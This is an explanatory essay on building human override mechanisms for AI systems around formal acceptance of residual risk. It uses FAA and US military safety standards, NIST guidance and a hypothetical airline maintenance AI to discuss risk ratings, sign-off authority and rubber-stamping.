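# Designing AI override mechanisms around formal human acceptance of residual risk

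## What an override is and what it means to accept the remaining risk

In formal risk acceptance, a safety engineering practice, engineers reduce a danger as far as they can, and a named official then decides in writing whether to go ahead despite the remaining risk. The greater the danger, the more senior the official has to be. The US armed forces work this way when they buy and field equipment. So does the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation and runs its air traffic control.

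AI systems now raise the same kind of decision. An organization that lets an AI block payments or schedule repairs usually keeps some way for a person to overrule it. Whoever overrules the system, or relies on being able to, takes on some risk, and it is often unclear who that person is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, lists unclear roles among the main reasons designers struggle to make oversight work.

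### Two kinds of override

An override occurs when a person sets aside what an AI system or its safeguards would otherwise do. A stopping override halts or reverses the AI's action, as when a driver brakes because the car's assistance system is steering toward a parked van. A permitting override lets something go ahead despite a block, limit or warning, as when a bank clerk speaks to a customer by phone and then releases a payment that fraud software had frozen.

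Published guidance tends not to distinguish the two kinds of override. *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It calls for clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose results do not fit its intended use, which are all stopping overrides. The chapter also lists "appeal and override" among the things a monitoring plan should cover, but does not specify which kind of override it means. Gaube and colleagues likewise group halting, modifying and overriding an output together as forms of intervention.

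The risk depends on whether an override stops or permits an action. A stopping override is a safeguard, and the main danger is that it comes too late or never comes. A permitting override removes a safeguard, so the danger begins when the override succeeds.

### A maintenance example

A hypothetical airline has 100 aircraft and an AI that plans their maintenance. The AI places about 12 holds a day on aircraft it predicts will develop a fault, and about 1 in 20 of these predictions is correct. A supervisor can release a held aircraft, which is a permitting override. The AI also clears aircraft by itself, and a person can block a clearance, which is a stopping override.

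At a hit rate of 1 in 20, twelve holds a day include an average of 0.6 correct holds and more than 11 false alarms. A supervisor who released every held aircraft without looking would be right 19 times out of 20, but would also send out an aircraft with a developing fault about 220 times a year. Not every such fault is dangerous, but the supervisor cannot tell from the hit rate which ones are.

The clearances are harder to judge. The 1-in-20 figure covers only holds, so it can't be used to work out how many faulty aircraft the AI clears. A hold also brings an aircraft to the supervisor's attention, but nothing flags a wrong clearance, so the person who could stop it has to notice the problem unprompted.

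### Hazard, risk and residual risk

The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023) defines a hazard as a condition or object with the potential to cause or contribute to an incident or accident. A hydraulic pump that is wearing out is a hazard. Risk, as NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) uses the word, combines how likely a harmful event is with how bad it would be. The risk from the pump is the chance that it fails in flight together with the consequences if it does.

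NIST uses the definition of residual risk from the international standards body ISO, which is "risk remaining after risk treatment". Treatment covers everything people do to reduce a risk. For the worn pump, it might include routine inspections, a backup hydraulic system and the AI's hold. When the supervisor releases the aircraft without an inspection, the hold no longer applies and the residual risk rises. An override can therefore change the residual risk in the middle of a shift, long after engineers have finished the design.

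Some residual risk always remains. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) use a playground as an example. The builder can limit the height of a fall, soften the ground and round off the edges, but a child will still occasionally get hurt, so the builder can only aim to make injuries rare and minor. They argue that no method will fully align robots with human values if the robots keep learning after they leave the factory. The EU's AI Act starts from a similar premise. Gaube and colleagues describe the human oversight it requires as a way to reduce residual risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate.

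The definitions differ in ways that affect the airline. FAA defines residual risk as *predicted* severity and likelihood, so the official who accepts it is relying on a forecast that may turn out wrong. The agency therefore expects a monitoring plan for medium and high residual risks, with targets that staff can use to check the forecast. NIST's second definition, in the Core chapter, is the sum of all unmitigated risks. Under that definition, the airline should consider more than the aircraft in front of the supervisor. One release may add very little risk, but the AI places more than 4,000 holds a year.

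The Pentagon dropped the term "residual mishap risk" when it revised its system safety standard. Rodriguez (2012) explained why in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the standard. The old concept required acceptance only once, and it encouraged program staff to "close" a hazard and stop looking for ways to reduce it. It also did not fit Pentagon policy, which since March 2007 had required acceptance before any exposure of people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. Rodriguez objects to treating the residual risk as final. Her objection does not apply to NIST's wording if someone estimates the risk again whenever the safeguards change, which can happen several times a day with overrides.

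### What acceptance is

NIST lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting a risk among the ways an organization can respond to it. The FAA defines acceptance as the decision by the appropriate management official to authorize the operation without additional mitigation. Its policy does not compel any official to accept a risk, and acceptance is a decision only if the official can refuse.

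The military definition that Rodriguez reproduces is almost circular: acceptable risk is risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without additional mitigation. It contains no number and no test of reasonableness, so the decision depends heavily on who that authority is and how carefully the person decides. Van Lier and colleagues go further, requiring that the remaining risk of harm be limited and justified and that its assessment stay open to revision. An airline could adopt the military rule about who decides and still require the signer to meet those conditions.

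A signature is weaker evidence of acceptance than it looks. The FAA states that the manager's signature on a risk memo is "for documentation/record purposes only". If managers learn of a hazard in an existing operation and let the operation continue, they have accepted the risk by default, whether or not anyone has signed. Under the same policy, however, a planned change cannot proceed without a signature.

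That distinction also applies to overrides, though the FAA did not write it with them in mind. Releasing a held aircraft resembles a planned change. Nothing happens until the supervisor acts, so the airline can build the software to block a release that lacks the right person's acceptance. The AI's clearances resemble a continuing operation. If managers discover that the AI has been clearing aircraft with worn pumps and leave it running while they decide what to do, they are already accepting the risk, and a signature a month later would only record that. A sign-off can therefore act as a gate for permitting overrides. When the airline relies on stopping overrides, a sign-off can act as a gate only if the airline requires it before switching on the automatic clearances, or switches them off until someone has decided.

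### What acceptance is not

Accepting a risk is different from approving a design. Under the FAA policy, an official who approves a safeguard agrees to put it in place as described, and a different official may accept the risk that remains. For example, a new aircraft has to fly before the regulator can certify its design, so somebody must accept the risk of those test flights while approval is still pending. A notice about the FAA's flight test order calls accepting this risk "an inherent responsibility of FAA flight test managers".

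Operating a system is also different from having the authority to accept its risk. The FAA points out that regulators do not own the systems they oversee. Airlines and other providers own and control their operations, and can shut them down if necessary. Similarly, within a company, the person at the controls may not be the person with authority over the risk. The airline's software may let the supervisor release an aircraft with one click, but that access does not establish that the supervisor is senior enough to accept the remaining risk.

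Legal liability concerns who pays or faces punishment after harm has occurred. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a larger share of compensation, as the law might require. He is writing about moral responsibility in general, but the point also applies to risk acceptance. An acceptance record identifies who decided to run a risk, but a court may still order the airline or the company that built the AI to pay.

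The airline's head of engineering may have approved the AI, the supervisor may operate it, and the company may carry the liability, but none of this establishes who accepted the risk of flying a particular aircraft today after the hold on it was overridden.

### Tying each override to a name

The design examined here would require the organization to name in advance a person, of a rank that matches the risk, to accept the risk of each permitting override and of each decision to rely on a stopping override as a safeguard. Stopping the AI would not itself need this acceptance. A mechanic who sees a cracked wheel on an aircraft the AI has cleared should be able to stop the aircraft without first finding a vice president. But a named person would have to accept the risk of the earlier decision to let the AI clear aircraft on the assumption that a mechanic will be there, see the crack and have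 time to act.

The FAA already requires more senior officials to accept higher risks. When an issue involves more than one of its internal divisions, only the heads of those divisions can accept a high risk, while medium risks go to the managers responsible for the matter. The agency generally wants decisions made at the lowest level that has both responsibility and authority. The US military has a similar system, based on a matrix of severity and probability.

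Formal acceptance of the remaining risk is a response to diffuse accountability, in which so many people share a decision that none of them can be held to answer for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He argued that two familiar responses, assigning responsibility to the hierarchy or to the group as a whole, both distort the notion of responsibility. He proposed personal responsibility instead, under which people answer for an outcome insofar as they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

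Suppose one of the released aircraft has an accident. The vendor trained the model, a data team chose the threshold for a hold, a manager bought the system, and a supervisor released the aircraft. The vendor did not know how the airline would treat the holds. The supervisor could not keep 12 aircraft on the ground every day and still run the timetable. Anyone else on that shift would have released the aircraft too. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this last argument the excuse from alternative cause and rejects it, because if it clears one person it clears all the others, and then nobody is responsible.

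Accepting the risk beforehand weakens these excuses. A signer who has read an honest account of the risk and was free to refuse cannot plead ignorance or compulsion. Thompson proposes a similar remedy, in which organizations specify which individuals are responsible for which decisions and give them the independence and information the job requires. Most of the people he would appoint oversee the structure of an organization rather than single decisions, so applying his remedy to the release of one aircraft goes somewhat beyond what he proposed. He also concedes that it is ironic to solve the problem of too many hands by adding more people, though with more precisely defined duties.

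Thompson's cases show what happens without such definition, and how little a title achieves by itself. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the workers did not know who was in charge. Several government agencies shared the oversight of drilling, and none had overall authority. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States created a National Intelligence Director with personal responsibility for coordinating the intelligence agencies. Thompson says the director never received the authority over budgets and personnel the job needed. He also accepts that an organization often does far more harm than any one person in it, so naming the supervisor who signed a release cannot fully account for a crash.

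A person without real power over a decision can still sign for it, and this leads to rubber-stamping, which is approval without real examination or a real chance to refuse. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of human control when it gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency. In an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim ask whether the human in the loop can overrule the tool or can only observe it and report. Even people who can refuse may stop doing so.

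Measures against diffuse accountability can make rubber-stamping worse. If the airline requires the supervisor's signature on every release, it will always know who released an aircraft. But the supervisor will have to sign up to 12 releases a day, overriding holds that are wrong 19 times out of 20, and will soon learn that signing is nearly always safe. The acceptance records would then be complete but would not show that anyone had weighed the risk.

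## Rating the remaining risk when software is in control

Before anyone can accept the risk of releasing a held aircraft, somebody has to estimate it. The signer's rank depends on that estimate, so a wrong rating can send the decision to the wrong person. The US armed forces rate risks with MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which covers hardware and software. For software, engineers look at how much control the program has and whether anything can intervene in time. An airline could use the standard's tables to estimate how much protection a human override provides.

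### The current edition

The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E remains in force with one amendment, Change 1. GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue of standards (*MIL-STD-882E Change 1*, 2023) lists the amended version of September 27, 2023 as active and most current. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cites MIL-STD-882E in a supplement dated May 1, 2026. Change 1 mainly added the protection of civilians. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes the other edits as minor and lists no change to the rating tables.

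A joint working group, chartered in 2021, has been considering a larger revision. It first looked for an outside standard that could replace MIL-STD-882E. Hales reports that the group identified 31 candidates, found only one viable and rejected it, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before exposing people to a hazard. The group then listed 62 gaps in the existing standard. In October 2024, two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), said the Air Force would publish a new edition, 882F, in increments if the group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved. An 882G would follow.

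### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

The Department of Defense rates each hazard by severity and probability. A Catastrophic mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability, significant irreversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A Critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps involve lost working days or losses of at least $100,000, and anything smaller is Negligible.

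Probability levels run from Frequent down to Improbable, with a sixth level, Eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment can't move a hazard to Eliminated. An airline that trains a mechanic to look for the worn-pump hazard therefore can't claim that the training has eliminated it.

The matrix assigns each combination one of four risk levels. The numerical bands below come from an optional appendix. A program can set its own bands but has to document them.

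| Probability | Example band | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

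A catastrophic hazard never falls below Medium unless engineers eliminate it.

To rate the risk of releasing a held aircraft, the airline also needs to know how likely an aircraft flying with a developing fault is to crash before anyone repairs it. Suppose its engineers estimate that chance at 1 in 10,000. Only 1 hold in 20 is correct, so releasing one aircraft without an inspection carries a 1 in 200,000 chance of a crash. That probability is rated Remote and a crash is rated Catastrophic, so the risk is Serious.

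The rating changes if the airline counts differently. If the supervisor releases every held aircraft for a year, there are 4,380 releases and the chance of at least one crash is about 2 percent. This is Probable, so the risk is High. A single aircraft would go through about 1,100 such releases over a 25-year service life, with a crash risk of about 0.5 percent. This is Occasional, and the risk is again High.

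All three ratings describe the same practice. The Department of Defense defines frequency as the number of mishaps during a specified exposure, such as flight hours or years of service, and lets the program choose the exposure. The airline should match the exposure to the decision. A supervisor deciding about one aircraft accepts the risk of one release, but a manager who lets supervisors release aircraft routinely accepts the risk of a year's releases. Someone who wanted a lower rating for the routine practice could get it by rating one release at a time.

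### Where an override ranks among safeguards

After rating a hazard, engineers look for ways to reduce it. The Department of Defense lists the options in decreasing order of effectiveness:

1. Eliminate the hazard through the choice of design or material. The airline could buy aircraft that do not use hydraulic pumps.
2. Change the design to reduce the severity or probability of a mishap, for example by adding a backup hydraulic system.
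3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt the sequence leading to a mishap, such as a lock that prevents the dispatch of an aircraft with low hydraulic pressure.
4. Provide warning devices, such as an alarm when the pressure drops.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. An instruction to inspect the pump belongs here.

For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programs should avoid relying on the last group alone.

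The list does not include overrides, but it is fairly clear where they fit. If the airline's software physically prevents anyone from dispatching a held aircraft, the hold is an engineered feature. If the supervisor can release the aircraft with one click, the hold works more like a warning, because it stops the aircraft only if the supervisor heeds it. A permitting override can move a safeguard down the list without any change to the hardware.

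Stopping overrides start at a lower safeguard level. If the AI has cleared an aircraft and a mechanic must notice a worn pump unprompted, the safeguard depends on procedure and training. If that mechanic is the only protection against a wrong clearance, the airline is doing what the standard says to avoid. An independent pressure alarm would raise the safeguard one level.

The Department of Defense also requires programs to confirm, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, that every safeguard they select is effective. An airline that wanted credit for the mechanic's check would have to show that mechanics do catch worn pumps on cleared aircraft.

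### Why software does not get a failure probability

The release calculation relied on a known hit rate, which the airline does not have for the AI's clearances. For hardware, engineers could estimate a missing rate from the failure records of many similar pumps. The Department of Defense rejects this approach for software. Its standard calls determining the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" and says that the probability cannot be based on historical data.

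The reason given is that software is generally specific to one application. Pumps of the same model wear out in similar ways, so one airline's records are useful to another. Software doesn't wear out, but a flaw in it produces the same wrong answer whenever it gets the input that triggers the flaw, and how often that happens depends on where people use it. An AI that misjudges pumps in very cold weather might work perfectly in Florida and fail every week in Alaska.

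Aviation regulators work from a similar premise. According to DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software quoted in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of a software error the way they do for random hardware failures.

Instead of a probability, the military standard uses the software control category, which rates how much authority the software has and what could stop it. Engineers combine the category with the severity of the possible mishap to get a criticality index from 1 to 5:

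| Software control category | Main definition | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The software acts, and nothing can safely detect a problem and intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-Autonomous | The software acts, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant Fault Tolerant | A control entity must complete the command, and redundant, independent protections cover each defined hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
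| 4. Influential | The software informs an operator, but avoiding a mishap does not require the operator to act | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No Safety Impact | The software has no control over safety-significant hardware and provides no safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Some displays also count as software control. A display is Semi-Autonomous, even if it controls no hardware, when an operator must act immediately on what it shows and a software fault would let a mishap happen.

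The index sets the minimum work, called the level of rigor, that engineers must do before they can judge the software's contribution to risk. It is not itself a risk level. At index 1, engineers analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2, they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3, the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

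Under Table VI of the standard, a program that leaves the tasks for index 1 unspecified or incomplete must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The rating is Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4. The program manager must then document a choice between paying for the missing work and preparing a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the risk at that level. A manager cannot treat an untested function as safe just because nobody has found a fault in it.

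### What a human check is worth

Suppose the airline's AI clears aircraft right up to departure and nobody else checks the pumps. The software is Autonomous, and since a crash is Catastrophic, its index is 1. The airline then adds a human safeguard by moving the clearances to an hour before departure, so that a mechanic has time to block one.

This may not be enough to make the software Semi-Autonomous. The Department of Defense requires time for "predetermined safe detection and intervention", and assumes in a note to the definition that fault detection alerts whoever has to act. The airline's mechanic has an hour but gets no alert, so has no particular reason to look at the pump. For the software to qualify, the airline would probably need something like a pressure sensor that works independently of the AI and alerts the mechanic.

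Even with the sensor, the index stays at 1, because having time to intervene does not improve it when the possible mishap is Catastrophic. The same is true for Marginal and Negligible mishaps, whose indexes also stay the same. Moving from Autonomous to Semi-Autonomous improves the index only for Critical mishaps, from 1 to 2.

To reach index 2, the airline would have to limit the AI to recommending clearances and keep each aircraft on the ground until a mechanic completes the clearance. It would also need redundant, independent protections, such as the pressure sensor and a physical inspection, for each hazardous condition it has defined. A mechanic who confirms a clearance by reading the AI's screen does not provide redundant or independent protection.

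If a distracted mechanic does nothing, the aircraft leaves under the Semi-Autonomous arrangement but stays on the ground under the Redundant Fault Tolerant one, which requires the mechanic's approval instead of relying on the mechanic to stop the departure. By switching to the second arrangement, the airline avoids only the code analysis. It must still analyze the requirements, architecture and design, and test the software in depth.

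The tables therefore give little credit for a human override at Catastrophic severity, and none for one that depends on somebody stepping in. This is sensible, since that kind of override can fail because the person is busy. But the tables do not measure how carefully a person completes a command. If each of the airline's 100 aircraft gets one decision a day, the AI will recommend about 88 clearances, and a mechanic could approve them all without looking. The software might still qualify as Redundant Fault Tolerant, and only the separate requirement to validate safeguards would expose the problem.

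The control entity might be software. The standard's list of definitions does not include the term, but the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which supplements the standard, defines a control entity as "a human or software" with authority to command the system. Only an "operator" has to be a person. On that reading, a second AI could complete the first AI's clearances and help the airline reach index 2. An organization that wants a person to make the decision should say so.

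The software tables suit permitting overrides less well than the matrix does, because a release transfers control from the software to a person. However, if the airline already relies on a software rating that includes the AI's hold as one of the redundant protections against some other failure, releasing the aircraft removes that protection, and the rating no longer applies to that aircraft.

An optional appendix gives human action more weight. Its example criteria rate a known software defect by the number of independent protections that remain between the defect and a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is Serious if one "interlock or human action" remains, Medium if two remain, and Low if three remain, so a human action counts as much as an interlock. However, the criteria for High mention only interlocks, so a defect that leaves one human action and no interlock fits both Serious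 and High. The higher rating is more consistent with the order of preference among safeguards, which puts procedures last.

### Adapting the tables for AI

For AI, the single step from index 1 to index 2 matters more than it first appears. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) studied this problem for the Navy using two fictional delivery robots. Each robot carries a hazardous package and follows GPS waypoints, then switches to an image-recognition network as it approaches the recipient. Giving the package to the wrong person would be a Catastrophic mishap.

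If the network were Autonomous or Semi-Autonomous, its index would be 1 and engineers would have to analyze its code. One common method checks whether each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome on its own. This works for software made of explicit rules, but a neural network's behavior depends mostly on numbers it learned in training. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that engineers likely could not complete all the required tasks. They advise designers to reduce either the severity of the possible mishap or the AI's autonomy. They treat Redundant Fault Tolerant as the safest category available when the AI controls hardware or supplies critical information.

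That advice avoids the code analysis, but Index 2 still requires analysis of the architecture and design. The paper's own list of questions includes what such analysis means when even the developer has a limited understanding of the network.

The Army has started to change the method. Its Aviation and Missile Command certifies that equipment is safe for soldiers to use. In an August webinar, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel (2024) described how the command's safety office was adapting its process. The office had begun updating its software safety regulation, including the criteria for judging how much control software has and for setting the level of rigor. Mutuel presented this as work in progress and did not publish replacement tables.

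The office sorts AI systems by their relationship to people, from tools that assist a person, through human-AI teams, to AI that decides or acts by itself. It divides the last group into systems that people can override and systems that they cannot, and it does not expect to receive the second kind for certification. But the overridable label is a poor guide to safety. Under MIL-STD-882E, an AI that a person can technically override would still be classed as Autonomous if the person had no time to do so.

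The office also recommends system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, a method that looks for unsafe control actions as well as component failures. As Mutuel explains, a control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- Nobody provides it when it is needed.
- Somebody provides it when it creates a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or out of sequence.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon.

All four apply to overrides. A mechanic may fail to stop a cleared aircraft, or stop it only after it has left the gate. A supervisor may release an aircraft that has a worn pump, or release one for a single flight and forget to restore the hold. All of these can happen without the AI or the aircraft malfunctioning at that moment, so an engineer who looked only for broken parts could miss them. The analysis also covers training and workplace culture, which influence whether people use an override. But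 it doesn't produce a probability, and Mutuel calls such methods "an avenue but not a complete solution".

The Pentagon is developing training along similar lines. *Workforce Development* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) outlines a course for safety engineers that includes a separate criticality index for AI and machine learning and AI-specific level-of-rigor tasks.

### Objections to the ratings

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, is the best-known criticism of risk matrices. It shows that a matrix can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one. The problem is worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, as is often true of aviation hazards. A matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

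The military matrix can produce such an error at the airline. Suppose a faulty maintenance platform has a 1 in 500 chance each year of killing one mechanic. The matrix rates this as Catastrophic and Occasional, so the risk is High. Suppose also that a flaw in the AI has a 9 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a crash that kills 200 people. This is Catastrophic and Remote, so the risk is only Serious. On average, the platform would kill 0.002 people a year and the AI flaw 0.18, which is 90 times as many. Yet the airline would send the decision to accept the platform's risk to a more senior official than the decision to accept the AI flaw's risk.

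This matrix underweights the largest disasters because Catastrophic has no upper limit, so one death and 200 deaths fall into the same column. The Remote band is also so wide that a risk near the top is almost 1,000 times as likely as one near the bottom. The Department of Defense permits tailored matrices with formal approval, and the airline could divide Catastrophic by the number of people at risk and split Remote into narrower bands. This would make ranking errors smaller and less common, but any matrix with broad cells will still rank some pairs of risks in the wrong order. The airline should therefore keep the underlying estimates and compare them directly when deciding which hazard to fix first.

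That remedy assumes the airline has estimates to keep. In *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification*, Hegna (2015) objects that MIL-STD-882E produces measures for software that engineers cannot compare with those for hardware. Hegna, a retired safety and reliability engineer, describes the work as "experienced but non-scholarly advocacy". He proposes running randomly chosen tests that represent real use, tolerating no errors, and converting the results into a failure rate with a stated level of confidence.

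By a standard statistical rule, if *n* randomly chosen tests produce no errors, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. The airline could have mechanics inspect the pumps on cleared aircraft. At 88 clearances a day, 3,000 inspections would take 34 days. If none found a fault, the airline could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 clearance in 1,000 was wrong. To be as confident that fewer than one in a million was wrong, it would need 3 million inspections, which would take about 93 years.

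Hegna's approach is practical for moderate error rates, and the airline would be wrong to ignore it just because the military standard does not require it. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough if other safeguards make a crash unlikely even after a wrong clearance. But the test result applies only while the AI and the aircraft stay similar to those tested, so a new version of the model or a new type of pump could make it worthless. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* accepts that failure rates are an imperfect way to describe software safety but argues that AI designers still need a rough idea of how reliable their systems have to be. The UK's Military Aviation Authority warns in its guidance that the differences between AI and traditional software may create safety risks that are "difficult to quantify" (MAA, 2025).

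Under Table VI, if the airline cannot complete the code analysis for an AI at index 1, it records a High risk and does not have to invent a failure probability. Someone with the authority to accept a High risk must then decide whether to go ahead. Because missing analysis counts against the AI, the developer has a reason to complete it or redesign the system.

The rating is still crude because Table VI groups all "unspecified or incomplete" tasks together, so an AI that has missed one test gets the same rating as one that nobody has tested. Completing every task does not prove that the AI is safe either, and the Department of Defense claims only that it increases confidence. If Nagy and Sivapragasam are right that some tasks are impossible for neural networks, every such AI at index 1 will always be rated High, however well its developers test it. An official who sees High on every form may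 stop paying attention to the rating. Listing the missing tasks next to it would at least let the official tell a well-tested AI from an untested one.

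## Assigning each level of risk to a named person

At the airline, releasing one held aircraft without an inspection is a Serious risk, and letting supervisors do so all year is a High one. Each needs someone entitled to accept it. The US armed forces, the FAA and British military aviation all assign levels of risk to officials, but they disagree about whether the official who accepts a risk should also run the activity that creates it.

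### Three ladders of authority

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), or Instruction 5000.88, sets who can accept a risk according to its level. A program manager, who runs a single program such as a new helicopter, accepts Low and Medium risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, accepts Serious risks. Normally, only the component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a military service, can accept a High risk. The program's lead engineer must document the acceptance before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard.

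All three officials belong to the chain of command that buys equipment, so whoever accepts a risk to soldiers is also responsible for the cost and delivery date of the equipment that poses it.

At the FAA, the associate administrators and the chief operating officer of the air traffic organization, who head its divisions, accept High risks that cross internal boundaries. Assistant administrators do the same for staff offices. If air traffic staff discover an existing High risk, the chief operating officer must either approve the interim measures and accept the risk or order the operation to stop. Each division sets its own rule for Low risks.

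The FAA chooses the signer based on the initial risk, before any new safeguards take effect, so a junior manager cannot take over a High-risk decision by promising a fix. The US military chooses the signer based on the risk people will actually face, so a working fix can move the decision to someone more junior.

The British military adopted a system of duty holders for aviation after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Under Military Aviation Authority rules, each duty holder is a named officer who is personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying under their command. A duty holder who cannot make that risk tolerable, and as low as reasonably practicable, must refer it upward or stop the flying.

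| | US Department of Defense | FAA, for risks that cross divisions | British military aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Component acquisition executive (High) | Associate or assistant administrator, or air traffic chief operating officer (High) | Senior duty holder, the head of the service |
| Middle | Program executive officer level (Serious) | Managers with responsibility and authority for the matter (Medium) | Operating duty holder, a senior commander |
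| Bottom | Program manager (Medium and Low) | Set by each division (Low) | Delivery duty holder, such as a station commander |
| Link to the people at risk | User representative must agree to Serious and High risks | No separate representative in the table of signers | Duty holder commands the crews |

A British duty holder commands the crews whose lives are at risk. The US system adds a representative for the crews because the program manager who accepts the risk may never meet them.

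### The user representative

Under the Department of Defense instruction, a user representative takes part in the safety process throughout a system's life and must formally concur before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. When a service fields equipment, the representative under MIL-STD-882E is the command or agency designated to represent the users. For other events, such as a test, it is the command or agency responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk.

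The representative must be a peer of the official who accepts the risk, because a captain asked to agree to a general's decision would find it hard to object. A representative of equal rank can withhold agreement, which is in effect a veto.

The veto covers only Serious and High risks. If a program rates a hazard Medium when it should be Serious, the decision drops to the program manager and the user representative no longer has to agree. The lead engineer who assesses the hazard works for that same manager. The instruction does provide for independent review teams that report directly to the acquisition executive, who approves their members to keep out the program office's influence. But these teams look for critical issues that threaten the program or its mission, and they may never check how the engineer rated a particular hazard.

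For fielding, MIL-STD-882E's definition requires the representative to be designated under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the Pentagon's old process for deciding what equipment it needs. A new requirements process replaced it on January 15, 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Each service now has to make sure that somebody still designates the representative.

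Organizations that use AI have a harder problem because the people at risk are often outsiders. A bank's customers and an airline's passengers have no commanding officer to speak for them. An insider can do so, but shares the organization's interest in keeping payments moving or aircraft flying.

### The case for an independent signer

The best-known argument for taking such decisions away from the people who run a program comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003). The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights too, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. When a large piece came off in October 2002, managers let the next two missions, including Columbia's last, fly before engineers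 had established the cause.

The board objected that the shuttle program controlled its own waivers. A waiver lets a mission fly despite an unmet technical requirement, so it works much like a permitting override. The board counted 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. The managers who could grant waivers were also under pressure to launch on time.

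The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would set the technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the program's schedule or cost.

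The funding rule is essential to the proposal because an engineer who is independent in title but paid from the program's budget still has a reason to please the program. At the airline, the equivalent would be a chief inspector who alone could waive the AI's holds and had no stake in whether flights left on time.

An independent authority that is not held responsible for late launches has little reason to weigh the harm that delay can do. Program managers may also stop looking for problems themselves once they know that somebody else will check. The board reduced this second danger by leaving managers in charge of the missions. The authority could refuse a waiver, but the managers would still decide whether to fly after getting one.

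### The case for a signer who runs the program

The Pentagon moved in the opposite direction in November 2025, when Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers. He promised that each executive would be the "single accountable official for portfolio outcomes", able to act without waiting months or years for approvals (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*).

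The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, sets out the reasoning in its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*. The strategy is partly aimed at technical warrant holders, the experts who hold technical authority over systems. The department blames delays and cost overruns on having too many warrant holders without enough expertise, and complains that parts of the services have slipped into a checklist mentality. It wants program leaders to supervise and rate the experts who support them, whereas the Columbia board wanted technical experts to be independent of program leaders.

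The strongest argument for the reform is that the new executives should be able to act on a risk. The Department of War wants them to have more control over requirements and money, so an executive who learned of a hazard could pay for a redesign. It also wants program leaders to stay in their posts longer, which would make it harder to leave a risk for a successor. And delay can itself be dangerous if troops have to keep using older, less safe equipment.

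But the strategy also calls for a "mandate to accept more risk", and proposes rewarding managers who take risks that turn out well. It mostly concerns the risk of late or disappointing equipment, where managers usually learn the outcome fairly soon. The same reward would work badly for rare accidents. Releasing a held aircraft at the airline has a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a crash, so a supervisor who released every one without checking it would almost certainly earn the bonus each year.

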